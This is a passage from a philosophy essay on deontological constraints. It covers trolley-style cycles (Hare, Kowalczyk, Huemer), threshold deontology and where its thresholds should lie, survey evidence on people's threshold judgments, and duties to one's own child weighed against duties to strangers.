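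This avoids the pointless trauma, but it makes the distant past matter too much. Suppose that in 1990 you foresaw an ordinary footbridge case that you face in 2020. Whether you may push then depends on whether you also foresaw who would be on the bridge. Kowalczyk finds that hard to believe, and asks how far back one would have to look. If there may have been a time when your pushing was in everyone's interest, you can no longer be confident that it is wrong in the ordinary case either.

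Bentham's Bulldog takes this further and argues that committing now to decide between killing and letting die on consequentialist grounds would give everyone a better prospect. That may not be true for everyone. One reader thought that people drawing their places at random should agree to pull the lever, but added that in real life some people may be more likely than others to end up as the victim. Those at higher risk would have less reason to agree, like the islanders who know they will always live in Taurek's sparsely populated south.

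### One button for each person

Ex post deontology avoids these problems, because you never start pushing. Its difficulty is that you refuse to do something all three people would want. Hare argues against it by dividing the choice into three smaller ones.

Imagine a second track next to the first, with its own trolley, its own footbridge and three suitcases full of sand in the same positions. Button *a* moves A to the matching position at the second track. Buttons *b* and *c* do the same for B and C. If you move anyone, the suitcase on the second footbridge, whatever is inside it, will fall and stop the second trolley.

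If you leave A at the first track, A will die unless A is on the bridge, a risk of 2/3. If you move A, A will die only if A is on the bridge, a risk of 1/3. Button *a* makes no difference to B or C. Pressing it is like performing an operation that kills one patient in three to treat a disease that kills two in three. It seems you should press *a*, and the same goes for *b* and *c*. But pressing all three has the same result as pushing the lever in the original case. Barnett divided the rescue of the islanders in much the same way, but that rescue didn't require killing anyone.

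Kowalczyk thinks this argument is too quick. Suppose you know that if you press *a*, you will go on to press *b* and *c*, and that if you don't press *a*, you will press nothing. Then pressing *a* is in effect choosing to push the lever, so an ex post deontologist will refuse to press it.

The buttons also show how hard it is to apply constraints to risks. Almost anything you do has some tiny chance of killing someone. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) discusses absolutists, who think no amount of other good can justify breaking certain duties. If they treat a killing as infinitely bad, every act with any chance of killing has the same infinitely bad expected value. If they always minimize the risk of killing before they consider anything else, they will have to stay, in Kagan's phrase, "huddled in the corner".

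They could instead ignore risks below some threshold, such as 0.003. But then a commander would not be allowed to test a missile that has a 0.004 chance of hitting a building with 100 civilians. Another commander would be allowed to fire a missile that has a 0.002 chance of hitting a building with 99 civilians and a 0.002 chance of hitting one with 101, because each risk is below the threshold.

Barrington proposes filtering out acts that do too badly by one's duties in expectation, then choosing the remaining act with the highest expected value. This adapts the rule of choosing the best permissible option to cases of risk. Pushing the lever is certain to kill someone, so a strict enough filter excludes it. But pressing any one button has only a 1/3 chance of killing anyone, while pressing all three is certain to kill someone. A filter that tolerates a 1/3 risk and is applied to each button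 separately would permit all three. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, warns that absolute constraints can lead to this kind of result, where each of two acts is permissible but doing both is not.

### The timer

Kowalczyk replaces the buttons with a timer that you can stop at four different times. Who moves to the second track depends on when you stop it:

| When you stop the timer | Who moves | A's risk | B's risk | C's risk |
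|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | nobody, and the survivor is traumatized | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 12:30 | A, B and C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 13:00 | A and B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 13:30 | A | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Never | nobody | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

He assumes that when a choice affects only one person, you should give that person the better prospect. He also assumes that you expect to act rightly later if you have acted rightly so far. You can then work backwards from the end. At 13:30, stopping the timer helps A and affects nobody else, so you should stop it. At 13:00 you know this, so your choice is between moving A and moving both A and B. That choice affects only B's prospects, so you should stop the timer then. The same reasoning about C shows that you should stop it at 12:30 if you get that far.

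So at 12:00 you are choosing between moving nobody and moving all three. Moving all three is equivalent to pushing the lever, which ex post deontology forbids, so you have to stop the timer immediately. Two people die and the survivor is traumatized. If you had let the timer run, the same two people would have died, but nobody would have been traumatized.

An ex post deontologist could avoid this by planning to stop at 13:30, after moving only A. The second track would then hold only A and sand, so nobody could die in order to save anyone else. If you move B as well, A's body might stop the trolley before it reaches B, or B's might save A. Someone who objects to using people could at least give this as a reason for refusing to stop at 13:00. But refusing doubles B's risk of death and does nothing for A, whose chances are the same either way. Kowalczyk calls this "causal fetishism", caring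 more about how a death comes about than about the only person whose prospects are at stake. In the ordinary footbridge case, you can say that you refuse to push A because you care about A, but here you can't tell B that you refuse because you care about B.

### Seven options, each worse than the next

The problem may come from uncertainty. A believer in constraints might accept only the weaker principle that when you know exactly what will happen, you should do what turns out best for everyone, even if it involves killing. For example, you may kill someone who is about to die anyway if this saves another person. Kowalczyk argues that even this weaker principle leads to problems.

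In his shuffle case, everyone can see who is where. A is on the bridge first, then B, then C, then A again. On the hour you can leave, which stops the shuffle and lets the trolley hit the two people on the track. On the half hour you can push whoever is on the bridge. If you leave at the start, A will be mildly traumatized. Leaving counts as letting people die, while pushing counts as killing.

| Option | A | B | C | Why the next option is better |
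|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Wait until the end | lives | dies | dies | (b) saves B and is worse for nobody |
| (b) Push C at 12:30 | lives | lives | dies | (c) avoids killing C |
| (c) Leave at 12:00 | dies | dies | lives | (d) saves A and is worse for nobody |
| (d) Push B at 11:30 | lives | dies | lives | (e) avoids killing B |
| (e) Leave at 11:00 | dies | lives | dies | (f) saves C and is worse for nobody |
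| (f) Push A at 10:30 | dies | lives | lives | (g) avoids killing A |
| (g) Leave at 10:00 | lives, traumatized | dies | dies | (a) spares A the trauma |

The last option is worse than the first, so the comparisons form a cycle. Whichever option you choose, you should have chosen a different one.

You still have to choose, and you can work out what to do by reasoning backwards. At 12:30, C will die whatever you do, so you should push C to save B. Waiting at 12:00 therefore means killing C, so you should leave then. At 11:30, you know that if you don't push B, you will leave at 12:00, and A and B will both die. Pushing B would save A, so you should push. By the same reasoning, you should leave at 11:00, push A at 10:30, and leave at 10:00. So you leave at the start, which leads to the same two deaths as waiting until the end, and A is traumatized for nothing.

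The easiest way to break the circle is to reject the first step. You could hold that you may not kill C even though C is about to die, and wait until the end. That position is consistent, but B dies and C gains nothing. Bentham's Bulldog makes it harder to accept by supposing that falling from the bridge is less painful than being hit on the track, so that pushing C would be better for both C and B.

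You might reply that C still has a complaint at 12:30, because you could have saved C by leaving half an hour earlier. But B would then have to die because of what you failed to do at 12:00.

### Two wrong acts that help everyone

Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, reaches a similar problem with only two acts. Mary works in a prison where two prisoners, A and B, are unjustly being tortured with electric currents. She cannot stop the torture, but there are two dials. The first raises A's current and lowers B's by twice as much. The second does the reverse. Mary turns the first and then the second, which changes their levels of pain as follows:

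| | A's pain | B's pain |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 3 |
| After the first dial | 4 | 1 |
| After both dials | 2 | 2 |

Turning the first dial by itself seems wrong, because Mary would be torturing A more to help B. Turning the second after that seems wrong for the same reason, with A and B reversed. But turning both reduces the pain of both prisoners and harms nobody else. If a single dial had this effect, Mary should surely turn it.

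Huemer relies on two principles. The first is that whether some behaviour is permissible cannot depend on whether we count it as one act or two. The second is that if it is wrong to do one thing, and wrong to do another given that you do the first, then it is wrong to do both. The condition "given that you do the first" matters because an act that is wrong on its own may not be wrong if you also do the other. For example, if a bomb will explode when you cut only the red wire or only the blue one, then once you are cutting the red wire, you ought to cut the blue one too.

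Mary's prisoners might each agree to extra pain on condition that she turns the other dial too, in which case the paradox disappears. But a prisoner who deserves no torture may refuse to agree to any, just as you might prefer a punch in the nose to a bullet without consenting to the punch. Mary would then have to leave both prisoners at 3, though both would prefer 2.

A more promising reply is that turning the second dial is permissible *because* Mary has turned the first, and so completes a change that benefits everyone. Huemer asks what she should do if she finds A at level 4 and B at level 1, and cannot remember whether she or another guard turned the first dial. It would be strange if she had to find out who turned it before deciding whether to turn the second. He also imagines that she turns the first dial, quits her job, and meets the same two prisoners in another prison ten years later.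 Hardly anyone who believes in constraints would let her torture B then to make up for what she did to A. Huemer thinks that shortening the delay to one second should make no difference.

But what matters may be Mary's plan rather than the delay. If she turns the first dial only because she is about to turn the second, she can justify the whole plan to both prisoners at the start. In the other two cases she has no such plan. Huemer tries to answer this by supposing that she would have turned each dial without the other. That makes her less trustworthy with the dials, but it doesn't obviously make turning both wrong.

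A blog post, *Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?*, avoids the appeal to a single plan by giving the two acts to different people. Each perpetrator can inflict one unit of pain on the other's victim to reduce his own victim's pain by two units, but only if you press a button that makes both acts possible. Pressing it only enables two people to act wrongly, yet it leaves both victims better off. A believer in constraints can say that you may press it. Helping people wrong others is usually wrong, but this is much less clear when every victim ends up better off.

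Huemer's own solution is to accept, as a consequentialist would, that turning each dial is right. He admits that this is uncomfortable, because consequentialism also allows the killing in Transplant.

### Whether anyone could be in this position

Many readers of the post by Bentham's Bulldog rejected the cases altogether. One objected that no agent ever knows what will happen to several people in every respect but one, with no way to talk to them and no established expectations about what to do. He said he would keep following rules like "don't lie", confident that he would never have to swap suitcases full of people for suitcases full of sand. Another reader replied that the cases deliberately isolate a problem that also arises in messier situations, where it is easier to overlook.

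Another defence of rules was that they help people trust each other and protect us from our own bad reasoning when we want to believe that breaking a rule is justified. Bentham's Bulldog agreed but called this a kind of consequentialism, because it recommends rules for their results. That seems to describe the disagreement correctly. If you think killing is wrong only because people who allow themselves exceptions make terrible mistakes, you have no objection to it in a case where mistakes are impossible. Anyone who thinks it would still be wrong in that case can't dismiss the case as unrealistic.

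Some real choices have a similar structure. Kowalczyk mentions a survival lottery proposed for Allied bombers in the Second World War. The aircrews, at least, could have given or refused consent. A reply to Hare, *informed consent and the suitcase trolley problem*, argues that the consent we presume people in suitcases would give is not informed consent. But patients can give informed consent to a risky operation without knowing whether they have the hidden condition that will make it fatal. The more important difference may be that the people in the suitcases never actually consent.

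Bentham's Bulldog also describes a doctor with ten patients in comas. Nine have a fatal disease, and the medicine that cures it will kill the tenth, but the doctor cannot tell who that is. Surely the doctor should treat all ten. An ex post deontologist can agree, because the tenth patient's death is only a side effect, unlike the death at the footbridge.

### Circles without any killing

Willenken (2012), in *Deontic Cycling and the Structure of Commonsense Morality*, argues that almost anything recognizable as common-sense morality allows reasons to form a cycle, in which they favour B over A and C over B, but also favour A over C. If he is right, cycles are not the decisive objection to constraints that they would be if only people who believed in constraints faced them. He thinks cycles force a choice between common-sense morality and some very plausible views about rationality. They are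 also a problem for philosophers like Portmore, who try to reproduce common-sense verdicts by ranking outcomes, because a ranking cannot be cyclical.

*Action Individuation and Deontic Cycling* (2012) replies that the circles appear only if one tells acts apart in an idiosyncratic way. Simkulet (2014), in *The Deontic Cycling Problem*, attributes the circles to incomplete descriptions of the cases. One could develop these replies by including the alternatives in the description of an act. Pushing C when C would otherwise die is then a different act from pushing C when C would otherwise live, so no act appears twice in the circle. But this does not help with the timer or the shuffle, where working backwards requires you to compare only the options open to you at each moment.

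The hospital wards example from the discussion of limited aggregation contains a circle that involves no killing. On Hart's figures, five lost limbs outweigh a death, and a thousand lost fingers outweigh the five limbs, but the fingers do not outweigh the death.

One could build a timer around these patients too. If you let it run, you save the dying patient. If you stop it at the last opportunity, you save the five limbs instead. If you stop it at the opportunity before that, you save the thousand fingers. If you stop it at the first opportunity, you save the dying patient but give him a headache. Working backwards, you would prefer the limbs to the dying patient at the last opportunity, and the fingers to the limbs at the one before. So at the first opportunity you would save the dying patient and give him a headache, although you could have saved him without one by letting the timer run.

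Anyone who rejects constraints because of Kowalczyk's timer should therefore also give up this form of limited aggregation, as aggregate consequentialists already do.

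## Killing one person to save a plane with 400 passengers

*Deontology and the Arbitrary* (Ellis 1992) varies how many people a killing would save. Suppose terrorists have kidnapped someone and will kill him unless you murder somebody else. Most people who believe in constraints think you must refuse. Now suppose the terrorists have instead hijacked a plane with 400 people on board and will blow it up unless you commit the murder. Many of the same people think you may do it, and perhaps that you must.

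If constraints are *absolute*, both murders are wrong, however many people they would save. *Threshold deontology*, also called moderate deontology, lets you break a constraint when enough is at stake. Someone who kills for this reason has a *lesser-evil justification*. Unlike an attacker killed in self-defence, the victim has done nothing to lose their claim not to be killed. You may kill them only because the alternative is so much worse.

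Ellis thinks most people who are drawn to constraints prefer a view with thresholds. An example from Johnson's *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* (2019) makes it easy to see why. A man called Janik discovers that nuclear devices are about to kill everyone between Washington and Boston. He can stop them only with a detonator hidden inside an innocent bystander, and getting it out would kill that person. An absolutist has to tell Janik to let millions of people die, which is consistent but hard to believe.

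### Three formulas

Thomas Nagel suggested, as an example, that you may kill an innocent person if that is the only way to prevent fifty deaths. This could be an instance of several different rules. If *k* is the number of people you would kill and *s* the number you would save, you may kill when:

- *Fixed number:* *s* is at least 50
- *Ratio:* *s* is at least 50 × *k*
- *Fixed amount plus ratio:* *s* is at least 40 + 10 × *k*

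I chose these figures so that the rules agree when you have to kill one person. All three forbid the murder if it would save two people, and permit it if it would save 50, 400 or 1,000,000. They disagree if the terrorists want you to murder ten people:

| Rule | Fewest you must save | 2 saved | 50 saved | 400 saved | 1,000,000 saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 50 | wrong | may | may | may |
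| Ratio | 500 | wrong | wrong | wrong | may |
| Fixed amount plus ratio | 140 | wrong | wrong | may | may |
| Absolute constraint | no number is enough | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Act consequentialism | 10 | wrong | must | must | must |

A fixed threshold of fifty lives saved can't be right as it stands, because it would let you kill sixty people to save fifty. Requiring a net gain of 49 lives would avoid this, but it would let you kill a million people to save 1,000,049.

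The ratio avoids this. In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues further argue for it on the grounds that killing 100 people to save 200 seems equivalent to making a hundred separate choices between one life and two. A rule that adds a fixed amount to a ratio fits poorly with this equivalence. Suppose ten gangs have each hijacked a plane with 14 people on board, and each demands one murder. The rule forbids every murder, since 14 is less than the 50 lives needed to justify one. But if a single gang holds all 140 people and demands ten murders, the rule permits them, and it is hard to believe that the number of gangs matters.

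Zamir and Medina, in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, propose using mathematical threshold functions to decide when an act or legal rule may infringe a constraint. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, doubts that our judgments fit any such function. You might think you should kill ten innocent people only to save ten thousand, a ratio of a thousand to one. But you might also think you should use an atomic bomb that kills ten million people if this is the only way to save a human race of seven billion, a ratio of only 700 to one.

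Adding a fixed amount to the threshold can reconcile these two judgments. If you must save 5,000 people plus 500 for each person you kill, you need to save 10,000 to justify ten killings and about five billion to justify ten million. But the same rule requires saving 5,500 people to justify a single killing, so you would have to let the terrorists blow up the plane. A more complicated function could permit the killing in that case too, but with enough adjustments you would only be restating the verdicts you started with. Wonnell also warns that politicians could abuse this freedom by choosing which acts count as constrained and where the thresholds lie.

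A formula must also specify which harms count towards the total. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook, 2017) discusses two conditions that Samantha Brennan proposed in 1995. The first is that everyone who benefits must have some minimum at stake, so headaches do not count when the question is whether to commit murder. The second is that at least one of them must have as much to lose as the victim. This would forbid removing one person's arm to save a million people's thumbs. But if removing the arm would also save another person's arm, the second condition is met, and the million thumbs may then be enough to justify it.

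Cook would let every harm count a little, even a headache. But then it is unclear why enough headaches would not justify a murder, which is the result Brennan wanted to avoid.

### Why fifty and not seven

Ellis thinks the trouble goes deeper than the choice of formula. Threshold deontologists seem to accept four claims that cannot all be true:

1. There is some number of lives at which the murder stops being wrong.
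2. Any way of specifying that number is arbitrary.
3. That number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

Ellis defends the second claim by arguing that the two sides of the choice are *incommensurable*, meaning that they have no common measure. Murder is supposed to be wrong in itself, while the case for this murder is that it prevents deaths. He contrasts this with speeding on an empty road to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. People may disagree about how urgent the journey has to be, but speed limits exist to prevent death and injury, which is also the reason for breaking them here. The constraint against murder does not exist to reduce the number of deaths, because if it did, you should push the man off the footbridge.

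Ross would have left the matter to judgment. Ellis calls this kind of appeal "little more than bluff and rhetoric", because judgment needs something to go on. He is also unimpressed by the suggestion that there is an exact number which nobody knows. Someone who believes that a foetus becomes a person at a precise but unknown moment may be mistaken, but we could at least have missed some facts about persons. It is hard to imagine what we could still learn about 27 deaths that would explain why they justify a murder when 26 do not.

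The most popular reply is that the boundary is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, but some people are clearly bald. Ellis grants that murder might become right just as gradually. But if you say that this happens somewhere between 50 and 60 lives, you have to explain why it does not happen between 7 and 20. Wide agreement about what is red and what is orange fixes the range in which one colour becomes the other. He argues that agreement could not fix the range for murder, because you have to be able to criticize the morality of your own group.

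This seems right about vagueness, but Ellis may exaggerate how different the two sides are. On Steuwer's explanation of constraints, your victim could complain that you killed them, and each passenger could complain that you failed to save them. Both complaints are addressed to you, so it makes sense to ask which is more serious. The comparison doesn't produce a number, but it makes it less mysterious that there could be one. To get one, you would have to add up the passengers' complaints, which Steuwer avoids. If you compare each passenger's complaint separately with the victim's, 400 passengers have no stronger a case than five.

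Ellis's own solution treats moral requirements as a continuation of the law. A legislature that wanted to allow such killings would work out a reasonable range from the purpose of the law and then choose a number within it. The choice would be harmlessly arbitrary, as many legal limits are. He admits that this is only a hint of a theory. It also raises a problem for believers in constraints, since murder would then be wrong because the rule against it serves some purpose, which looks a lot like rule consequentialism.

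### One more passenger

Even if someone could justify setting the threshold at fifty lives, it would be odd for a single life to make so much difference. Suppose only 49 people are on the plane, so you have to let them die. If a steward then steps aboard, you may commit the murder and save all fifty, so the steward can rescue everyone on the plane by walking into the same danger. Larry Alexander raised this problem, and asked whether you could pull an extra person into danger yourself to reach the threshold.

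You could reply that people who create an emergency to justify a murder cannot appeal to that emergency. This answers the case where someone pulls the steward aboard, but not the case where the steward boards by accident. It may help that act consequentialism has a sudden change too. If all else is equal, it makes murdering one person to save one optional and murdering one to save two obligatory. Act consequentialists can at least explain why the change comes there, since two deaths are worse than one.

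Cook tries to make the change less abrupt by replacing the single threshold with a range. For example, you must not commit the murder to save fewer than 50 lives, you may do it or refuse if it would save between 50 and 100, and you must do it if it would save more than 100. He thinks this matches common sense, because our intuitions become fuzzy as the two sides approach equal weight and clear again when the stakes are very high.

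I doubt that fuzzy intuitions show this. If you can't tell whether 60 lives are enough, you are uncertain whether the murder is wrong, which is different from being confident that either choice is fine. The two sides also can't be equally weighty throughout the range, because if 50 lives exactly balanced the constraint, 51 would outweigh it.

A better explanation is that the options are on a par, in the sense Muñoz used to defend Taurek, so adding one passenger does not settle the matter. The incommensurability that Ellis complained about could therefore create the range, but it would not explain why the range starts at fifty.

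### What you must do above the threshold

Setting aside what committing a murder would do to you, it is hard to see why you could refuse to kill when the stakes are far above the threshold. The victim's claim is the main reason to let the passengers die. Once that claim is clearly outweighed, 400 people need your help and you have no comparably strong reason not to give it. Parity may explain why you can refuse near the threshold, but it is less plausible for Janik, who could save millions of lives.

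But even if you must commit the murder, you do not have an unrestricted duty to choose the best outcome. Suppose one murder would save the 400 passengers, and a second would save two people on the ground. Act consequentialists think you should commit both, because the second saves two people and kills only one. Anyone who accepts a threshold of fifty should think the second murder is wrong, because its victim has the same claim not to be killed as anyone else, and saving the plane does not require killing them.

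The ratio rule gives the wrong answer here if you apply it to the totals. Two murders would save 402 people, which is 201 for each victim and well above the required fifty. The rule that combines a fixed amount with a ratio gives the same wrong answer, since it requires only sixty lives for two murders. To avoid this, you have to justify each killing by the additional lives it saves.

When saving more people requires no additional killing, the number saved matters in the ordinary way. If murdering the same person could save either 300 passengers or all 400, you should save all 400, because the constraint gives you no reason to leave anyone out.

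### Whether it is still a constraint

Saul Smilansky argues that people who let consequences override constraints are pluralists rather than deontologists, because they sometimes put constraints first and sometimes consequences. Cook replies that the two are far from equal. If the threshold is as high as fifty to one, constraints settle almost every choice in which they come up. He also thinks breaking a constraint is always wrong to some extent, so you should apologize or make amends even when you were right to break it.

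The label does not seem very important. Ross gave weight to several kinds of duty, and he was clearly not a consequentialist like Moore. The charge that thresholds turn the view into consequentialism is more serious, but it is false of act consequentialism, because with a threshold of fifty you still may not commit one murder to prevent 49 others. A consequentialist could also forbid that murder by using a ranking like Portmore's, but such rankings are not impartial.

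Alexander objected that people suddenly become resources for others once the threshold is reached. One reply is that the stronger obligation takes priority on both sides of the threshold. The duty not to kill still applies above it, but the duty to rescue is stronger there.

Johnson tries to show that the constraint still applies to someone who is right to break it. She borrows Thomson's distinction between *infringing* a constraint (acting against it) and *violating* it (acting against it wrongly). Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, saves 10,000 people by giving a million dollars to a charity. Janik kills one bystander to save 10,001. Each saves 10,000 people on balance. Claudia can be proud and excited, but we would worry about Janik's character if he felt the same. We would expect him to hesitate, to mourn, and perhaps to find a way to honour the person he killed.

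Johnson thinks Janik should feel what Stephen de Wijze calls *tragic remorse*, which combines guilt and anguish with some pride in having done what was necessary. Ordinary remorse would imply that he should have done something else. The regret of a lorry driver who has run over a child through no fault of his own would not be enough, because Janik chose to kill. Unlike Cook, Johnson does not think that Janik did anything wrong, but she thinks his remorse is a way of continuing to respect his victim.

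This describes very well how a decent person would react. But a consequentialist can also want people to feel terrible about killing, since those who feel nothing are dangerous, so the remorse is not much evidence for a constraint. Johnson also derives the threshold from respect for persons, which she thinks requires you to consider everyone who will suffer if you do nothing. That explains why the passengers count, but it doesn't by itself explain why 400 of them are enough to justify the killing when five are not.

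### Asking people where the threshold is

Cook responds to the charge that the threshold is arbitrary by arguing that moderate deontology is supposed to describe common-sense morality. On his view, the threshold is therefore wherever people's considered judgments put it on average, and it may differ between cultures. Ellis had already rejected this. He wrote that if everybody agreed on a threshold of fifty and nobody could give a reason, their agreement would be "an utterly bizarre mystery" and we would learn nothing about moral theory from it.

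Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, collected judgments of the kind Cook needs. They recruited people online and excluded those who failed an attention check. In the first study, 110 people each read about one plan to save a group from a terrorist attack by killing one or more bystanders. They rated whether someone should carry it out, from −5 (very confident that he should not) to 5 (very confident that he should). Ratings above zero counted as being in favour:

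| Plan | Average rating | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Kill 99 to save 100 | −2.23 | 27% |
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 0.11 | 48% |
| Kill 1 to save 100 | 2.20 | 80% |
| Take a 2% risk of killing 1 to save 2 | 2.04 | 82% |

An act consequentialist should favour all four plans, and an absolutist should reject killing one person even to save 100. If the groups were similar, at most about 27% were consistent act consequentialists and at most about 20% were absolutists. The remaining half or so would have changed their answers with the numbers. These figures are rough because each group had fewer than forty people.

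The first two plans both save one life on balance but got quite different ratings, which suggests that people respond to the ratio and not the difference. In a second study, 135 people judged killing 1 to save 2, 10 to save 20, or 100 to save 200, and the average ratings were all close to zero. Another 129 people judged the same numbers in a more detailed story, in which Bob can destroy a stray missile heading for a house, but the explosion will kill people in a field. Again the difference had no clear effect, although between 77% and 80% were in favour. Ryazanov and colleagues acknowledge that these two studies were too small to detect a modest effect.

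Two larger studies added risk to the missile story. When 616 people considered killings with different probabilities, 72% were in favour if the expected number of lives saved for each life lost was 1.25, 74% if it was 2 and 88% if it was 5. It made no clear difference whether Bob would certainly kill one person or had a 1% chance of killing 100.

Uncertainty about the benefit did matter. Among 603 people in the last study, 84% were in favour when the missile was certain to hit the house, but only 40% were when it had a 1% chance of hitting a house containing a hundred times as many people. So no formula that uses only expected numbers fits all the answers. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that people may be averse to risk when they stand to gain, or may think that the duty to help leaves them more freedom than the duty not to kill.

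The results fit threshold deontology, but they don't show that people reason that way. Each person rated only one plan, so the data don't show any individual's threshold. The question was also whether someone *should* carry out the plan, so a person who thought killing one to save 100 was permissible but optional might have answered no.

Another possibility is that people did not believe the plan would work. In seven studies with 968 participants, Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, found that intuition overrides the outcomes people are told to assume. A consequentialist who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the bystanders will die without anyone being saved would refuse to kill 99 people to save 100, because that would save only 90 on average. They would accept killing one to save two or to save 100, because that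 would save 1.8 or 90 on average. They would also treat 1 against 2 like 100 against 200, without believing in any constraint. But this explains only part of the pattern, because a consequentialist would reject killing one to save two only if they thought the plan more likely to fail than to succeed.

Nelkin and colleagues argue that the results do not fit the view of consequentialists who count a killing as worse than an ordinary death either, because such people should still approve of killing one person to prevent two killings. This argument works for the terrorist attack but not for the missile, which someone fired by accident.

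There are more general doubts about such data. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, found in six studies with 719 participants that people's ranking of two acts can reverse when the question is asked differently. In *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, by Conway and Kahane, Conway argues that dilemmas can reveal the psychological processes behind moral judgments but not whether ordinary people are deontologists or utilitarians.

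Ryazanov and colleagues treat judgments about cases as evidence to be weighed against the plausibility of general principles. They do not claim that a majority can make an act permissible. On their approach, the studies give some reason to doubt that only a catastrophe can justify breaking a constraint, and some reason to prefer a ratio to a fixed number.

The results are more awkward for Cook, who thinks average judgments determine the threshold. About half of the people in the first study were willing to kill one person to save two, and in the missile story about 80% were. The deaths in the field were only a side effect, which many believers in constraints find easier to justify, but the bystander's death was necessary for the plan. Cook also insists that a view counts as deontological only if its thresholds are high. If a larger survey gave the same answers, he would have to accept a threshold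 near two or say that many people are wrong about when killing is justified, which would require some standard other than the average.

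## Saving your own child or several strangers

Everyone in the cases so far has been a stranger to you, apart from David, whom you merely liked. Now suppose you are on a sinking ferry and have time to unlock only one of two cabins. Your daughter is in one and two strangers are in the other. You can get off safely whichever door you open. In a second version, the other cabin holds ten strangers, and in a third, a hundred.

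Act consequentialists think you must save the strangers in all three versions. Most people disagree, at least about the first, but they could mean any of three things:

- You *may* save your daughter.
- You *must* save your daughter.
- You have *more reason* to save your daughter, but it would not be wrong to save the strangers.

The second claim implies the first, since anything you are required to do is also permitted. In *Permissible Partiality*, Stroud nevertheless tries to find grounds for the permission alone. This can seem hard, because the attachments for which we most want a permission, such as those to friends, spouses and children, are also the most likely to create duties.

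The third claim distinguishes reasons from duties. *Motherhood and Mistakes about Defeasible Duties* argues that you can have a moral reason to benefit someone without having any duty to do so, not even one that other considerations could override. If mothers had such a duty to do everything that might benefit their children, the burden would be intolerable. This argument is convincing about piano lessons, but less so about rescuing a child from a sinking ship. A father who opened the other door to save two people instead of one would seem to have failed his daughter. If a hundred people were behind that door, it would be much harder to say that he did anything wrong.

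Theron Pummer devotes a chapter of *The Rules of Rescue* to ties of this kind, which he thinks can permit you to save fewer people and sometimes require it. His distinction between permitting and requiring reasons explains how. Your daughter's death would be a terrible loss to you, which gives you a permitting reason, as the loss of a hand would. If you also owe it to her, you have an additional requiring reason to save her.

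### Removing an option or adding weight

The constraint against killing rules out pushing the man off the footbridge, even to save five people. A duty to your daughter may rule out leaving her in the cabin, but it doesn't seem to work in the same way, because how much it matters depends on what she stands to lose. If she were safe on deck and only her phone were in the cabin, you would obviously have to save the strangers. And if both cabins held children of yours, a rule against leaving any of them would forbid every option, yet it seems clear that you should save two of your children rather than one.

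So it is more natural to think the duty adds weight to your daughter's side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, most defenders of special obligations think other considerations can outweigh them. This makes it harder to set aside the forbidden options before comparing outcomes, because you can't tell whether you may leave your daughter until you know how many people are in the other cabin. A threshold for killing creates the same difficulty, but on most views it matters only in a catastrophe, whereas a handful of strangers may be enough to outweigh your duty to your daughter.

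The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* gives an example based on work by Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert (2012). Suppose your duty to promote your child's good is five times as strong as your duty to promote a stranger's. You must then save your child rather than two strangers, but you must save ten strangers rather than your child.

Many people will want to say that you may save her in the second version too. For that, you need a permitting reason based on what her death would cost you. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it lets you put her life before the lives of up to thirty strangers:

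| Strangers in the other cabin | With the stronger duty alone | With the permitting reason as well |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | must save your daughter | must save your daughter |
| 10 | must save the strangers | may do either |
| 100 | must save the strangers | must save the strangers |

On this view, people who say you must save your daughter and people who say only that you may could both be right about different numbers of strangers. But there is no obvious reason to choose thirty rather than twenty or two hundred, and Ellis could object to this figure as he objected to a threshold of fifty deaths.

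A stronger duty to your child also leaves you less room to favour yourself. Suppose this duty is five times as strong as your duty to a stranger. If you may prefer one unit of your own good to as many as ten units for a stranger, you may prefer it to at most two units for your child. You may also sacrifice more of your own good for your child. If you may give up at most two units to give a stranger one, you may perhaps give up three or four to give your child one.

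If these figures applied to lives, you could save yourself and leave your daughter, or even two daughters, to drown. Most parents would find that appalling. To forbid it, you would have to make the duty to each child more than ten times as strong as the duty to a stranger, but then you would also have to save one daughter rather than ten strangers. Someone could easily believe that parents must die for their children without believing that they must let ten strangers die to save one child. To hold both views, you would have to say that your permission to favour yourself is weaker against your own child than against a stranger, not only that your duty to your child is stronger.

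### Godwin's fire and later consequentialists

William Godwin took the impartial side in *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* retells, you can save only one of two people from a burning room: Archbishop Fénelon, who is about to write *Télémaque*, or a chambermaid who turns out to be your mother. Godwin thought you should save Fénelon because he was worth more to humanity, and asked what magic there was in the pronoun "my" that could change this. After a public outcry, he replaced the chambermaid with a valet in later editions, but still held that you should save Fénelon.

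Godwin's conclusion is harder to accept than saving two strangers on the ferry, because there is one life on each side and he ranks the two people by their usefulness. But his question about the pronoun applies to the ferry too, since the strangers are presumably somebody's children.

Henry Sidgwick tried to show that a utilitarian need not be so severe. He argued that our natural affections lead us to help a small circle of people, and that if we stifled these affections we would be left with only "a very feeble counterpoise to self-love". People also come to expect help from those close to them, and suffer when they do not get it. And we usually know better how to help those close to us than how to help strangers.

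Frank Jackson developed the point about knowledge in 1991, comparing family life to crowd control at a football match. The police could let every officer roam the whole ground, or make each officer responsible for one sector. The second plan may work better, even though no sector matters more than another, because each officer gets to know a small area well. Similarly, people may do more good overall if each concentrates on a few others they know and care about.

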